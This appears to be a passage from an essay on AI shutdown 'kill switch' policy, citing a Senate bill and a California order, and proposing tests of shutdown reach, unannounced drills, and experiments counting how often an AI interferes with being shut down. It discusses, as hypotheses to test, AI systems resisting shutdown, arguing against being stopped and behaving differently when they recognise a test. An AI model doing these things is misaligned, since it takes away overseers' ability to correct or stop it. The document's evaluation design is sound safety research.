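Other politicians would put the decision elsewhere. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Senate proposal to make developers build in a shutdown mechanism. Stan reports that the proposal would leave the switch with the companies, and that Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. Company control would avoid a mistaken government order, but a company would have to decide whether to order a shutdown that would lose it money. Also in September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order telling state officials to work toward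 a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

### What would settle the disagreements

Companies could start measuring now whether a shutdown switch can reach every copy of a model. An outside team could try to run the model on computers or chips that had no permission to run it. Companies could also hold unannounced drills and publish the time from the first alert to a complete stop. If outside teams kept failing and the drills took minutes, the case for an engineered switch would be much stronger.

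To check whether a system would resist shutdown, testers could give it a long task, tell it partway through that they were about to shut it down, and count how often it interfered. They should vary whether the instructions clearly say to allow the shutdown and whether the shutdown would leave the task unfinished. If clear instructions stopped the interference, confusion would be the more likely explanation. If the interference persisted despite clear instructions and was more common when shutdown would leave the task unfinished, that would support Russell's argument.

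A test with no interference would be harder to interpret. If a system never interfered in 300 independent runs, testers could be about 95% confident that its true rate of interference under those conditions was below 1%. A rate just under 1% would still be far too high for an AGI doing millions of jobs, and a system that recognized the test might behave differently elsewhere.

**Are people good enough judges?** Researchers could give human overseers and an AI the same decisions, choosing ones whose right answers later become clear, and compare their error rates. They should include cases in which the AI argues against being stopped. If the AI were wrong less often than the overseers, it would have little reason to defer to them in the off-switch game, and designers would need another way to make it accept correction or shutdown.

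**Would a mandatory switch do more harm than good?** Hospitals and power companies could rehearse losing their AI systems and time how long their backups took to start working, while security teams tried to forge a shutdown order. If the backups took over quickly and the forgeries failed, the case against the Act would be much weaker. Otherwise, Congress would have good reason to require working backups before allowing anyone to order a shutdown.
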